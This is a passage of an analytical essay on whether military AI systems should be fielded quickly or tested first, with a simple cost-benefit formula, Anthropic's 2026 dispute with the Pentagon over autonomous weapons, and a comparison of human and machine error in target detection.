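There is a good case for fielding a system quickly. Soldiers under drone attack can die while officials finish paperwork for a defence that already works. If an opponent changes tactics every two months, the evidence from a year-long test will have expired by the time the system arrives. Early use in the field can also reveal failures that nobody would have thought to stage in a test.

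A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $q$ be the chance that the system has a serious fault, $d$ the chance that further testing would find it, $H$ the lives the fault would cost in service, $S$ the lives the system would save each month, and $t$ the delay in months. Further testing saves lives on balance if

$$q\,d\,H > S\,t$$

If a system has a 10% chance of a fault that would kill 200 people, a test with a 50% chance of finding the fault saves 10 lives on average. If the system would save three lives a month, a two-month delay for testing would lose six, so the authority should test. If it would save ten a month, the delay would lose 20, so the authority should field it now. Fielding now may well be right for a system that shoots down drones over a base, and testing first is probably right for one that selects buildings for bombing, so a single policy for "AI"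 is unlikely to suit both.

Unlike a waiver, permanent test ranges, conflict cases prepared in advance and red teams on standby reduce $t$ in the formula without reducing $d$. Thirty days might be enough to rerun a good set of conflict cases on a new model for a staff office, but it's unlikely to be enough to build a first assurance case for a weapon. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Military Times, argues that responsible AI should be treated as the same thing as operationally effective AI. He is right about the launcher detector, because one that relies on pads is neither responsible nor effective.

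Some developers think current models are too unreliable for certain uses at any speed. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might prove important for national defence. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that in the dispute that followed, Anthropic wanted contractual assurances against that use, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed any use it deemed lawful. Anthropic sued after the administration moved to stop agencies using its model and to label the company a supply-chain risk.

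A developer knows its models' failures better than most outsiders. Anthropic risked government business by taking this position, although the position may also help its reputation. The argument applies most directly to large general-purpose models and is much weaker for a narrow system, such as an interceptor that defends a ship against missiles, where engineers can list most of the conditions in advance. Some commanders set a similar standard. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must have confidence that AI is "going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

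### The comparison with human error

Supporters of AI weapons also reply that people make terrible mistakes, so it would be wrong to refuse to field a system because it sometimes fails if the people doing the job fail more often. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending as if to attack. A commander who had relied on the computer's data might have held fire.

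This argument is right about the standard, but an authority can't apply that standard by comparing two average error rates. Analysts differ, so a new disguise will usually fool only some of them. A thousand drones with the same detector will probably all make the same mistake, and an opponent who finds it can exploit it everywhere until somebody changes the software.

Analysts, like the detector, may have learned to look for pads, because that is where the launchers were in their training photographs. The authority should therefore test both on the conflict cases, such as launchers away from pads, and on the red team's disguises. If analysts find 60% of launchers away from pads and the detector finds 95%, relying on analysts alone would let more launchers escape. If the detector does better on ordinary images but much worse on disguised ones, its higher average is a poor reason to replace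 the analysts with it.
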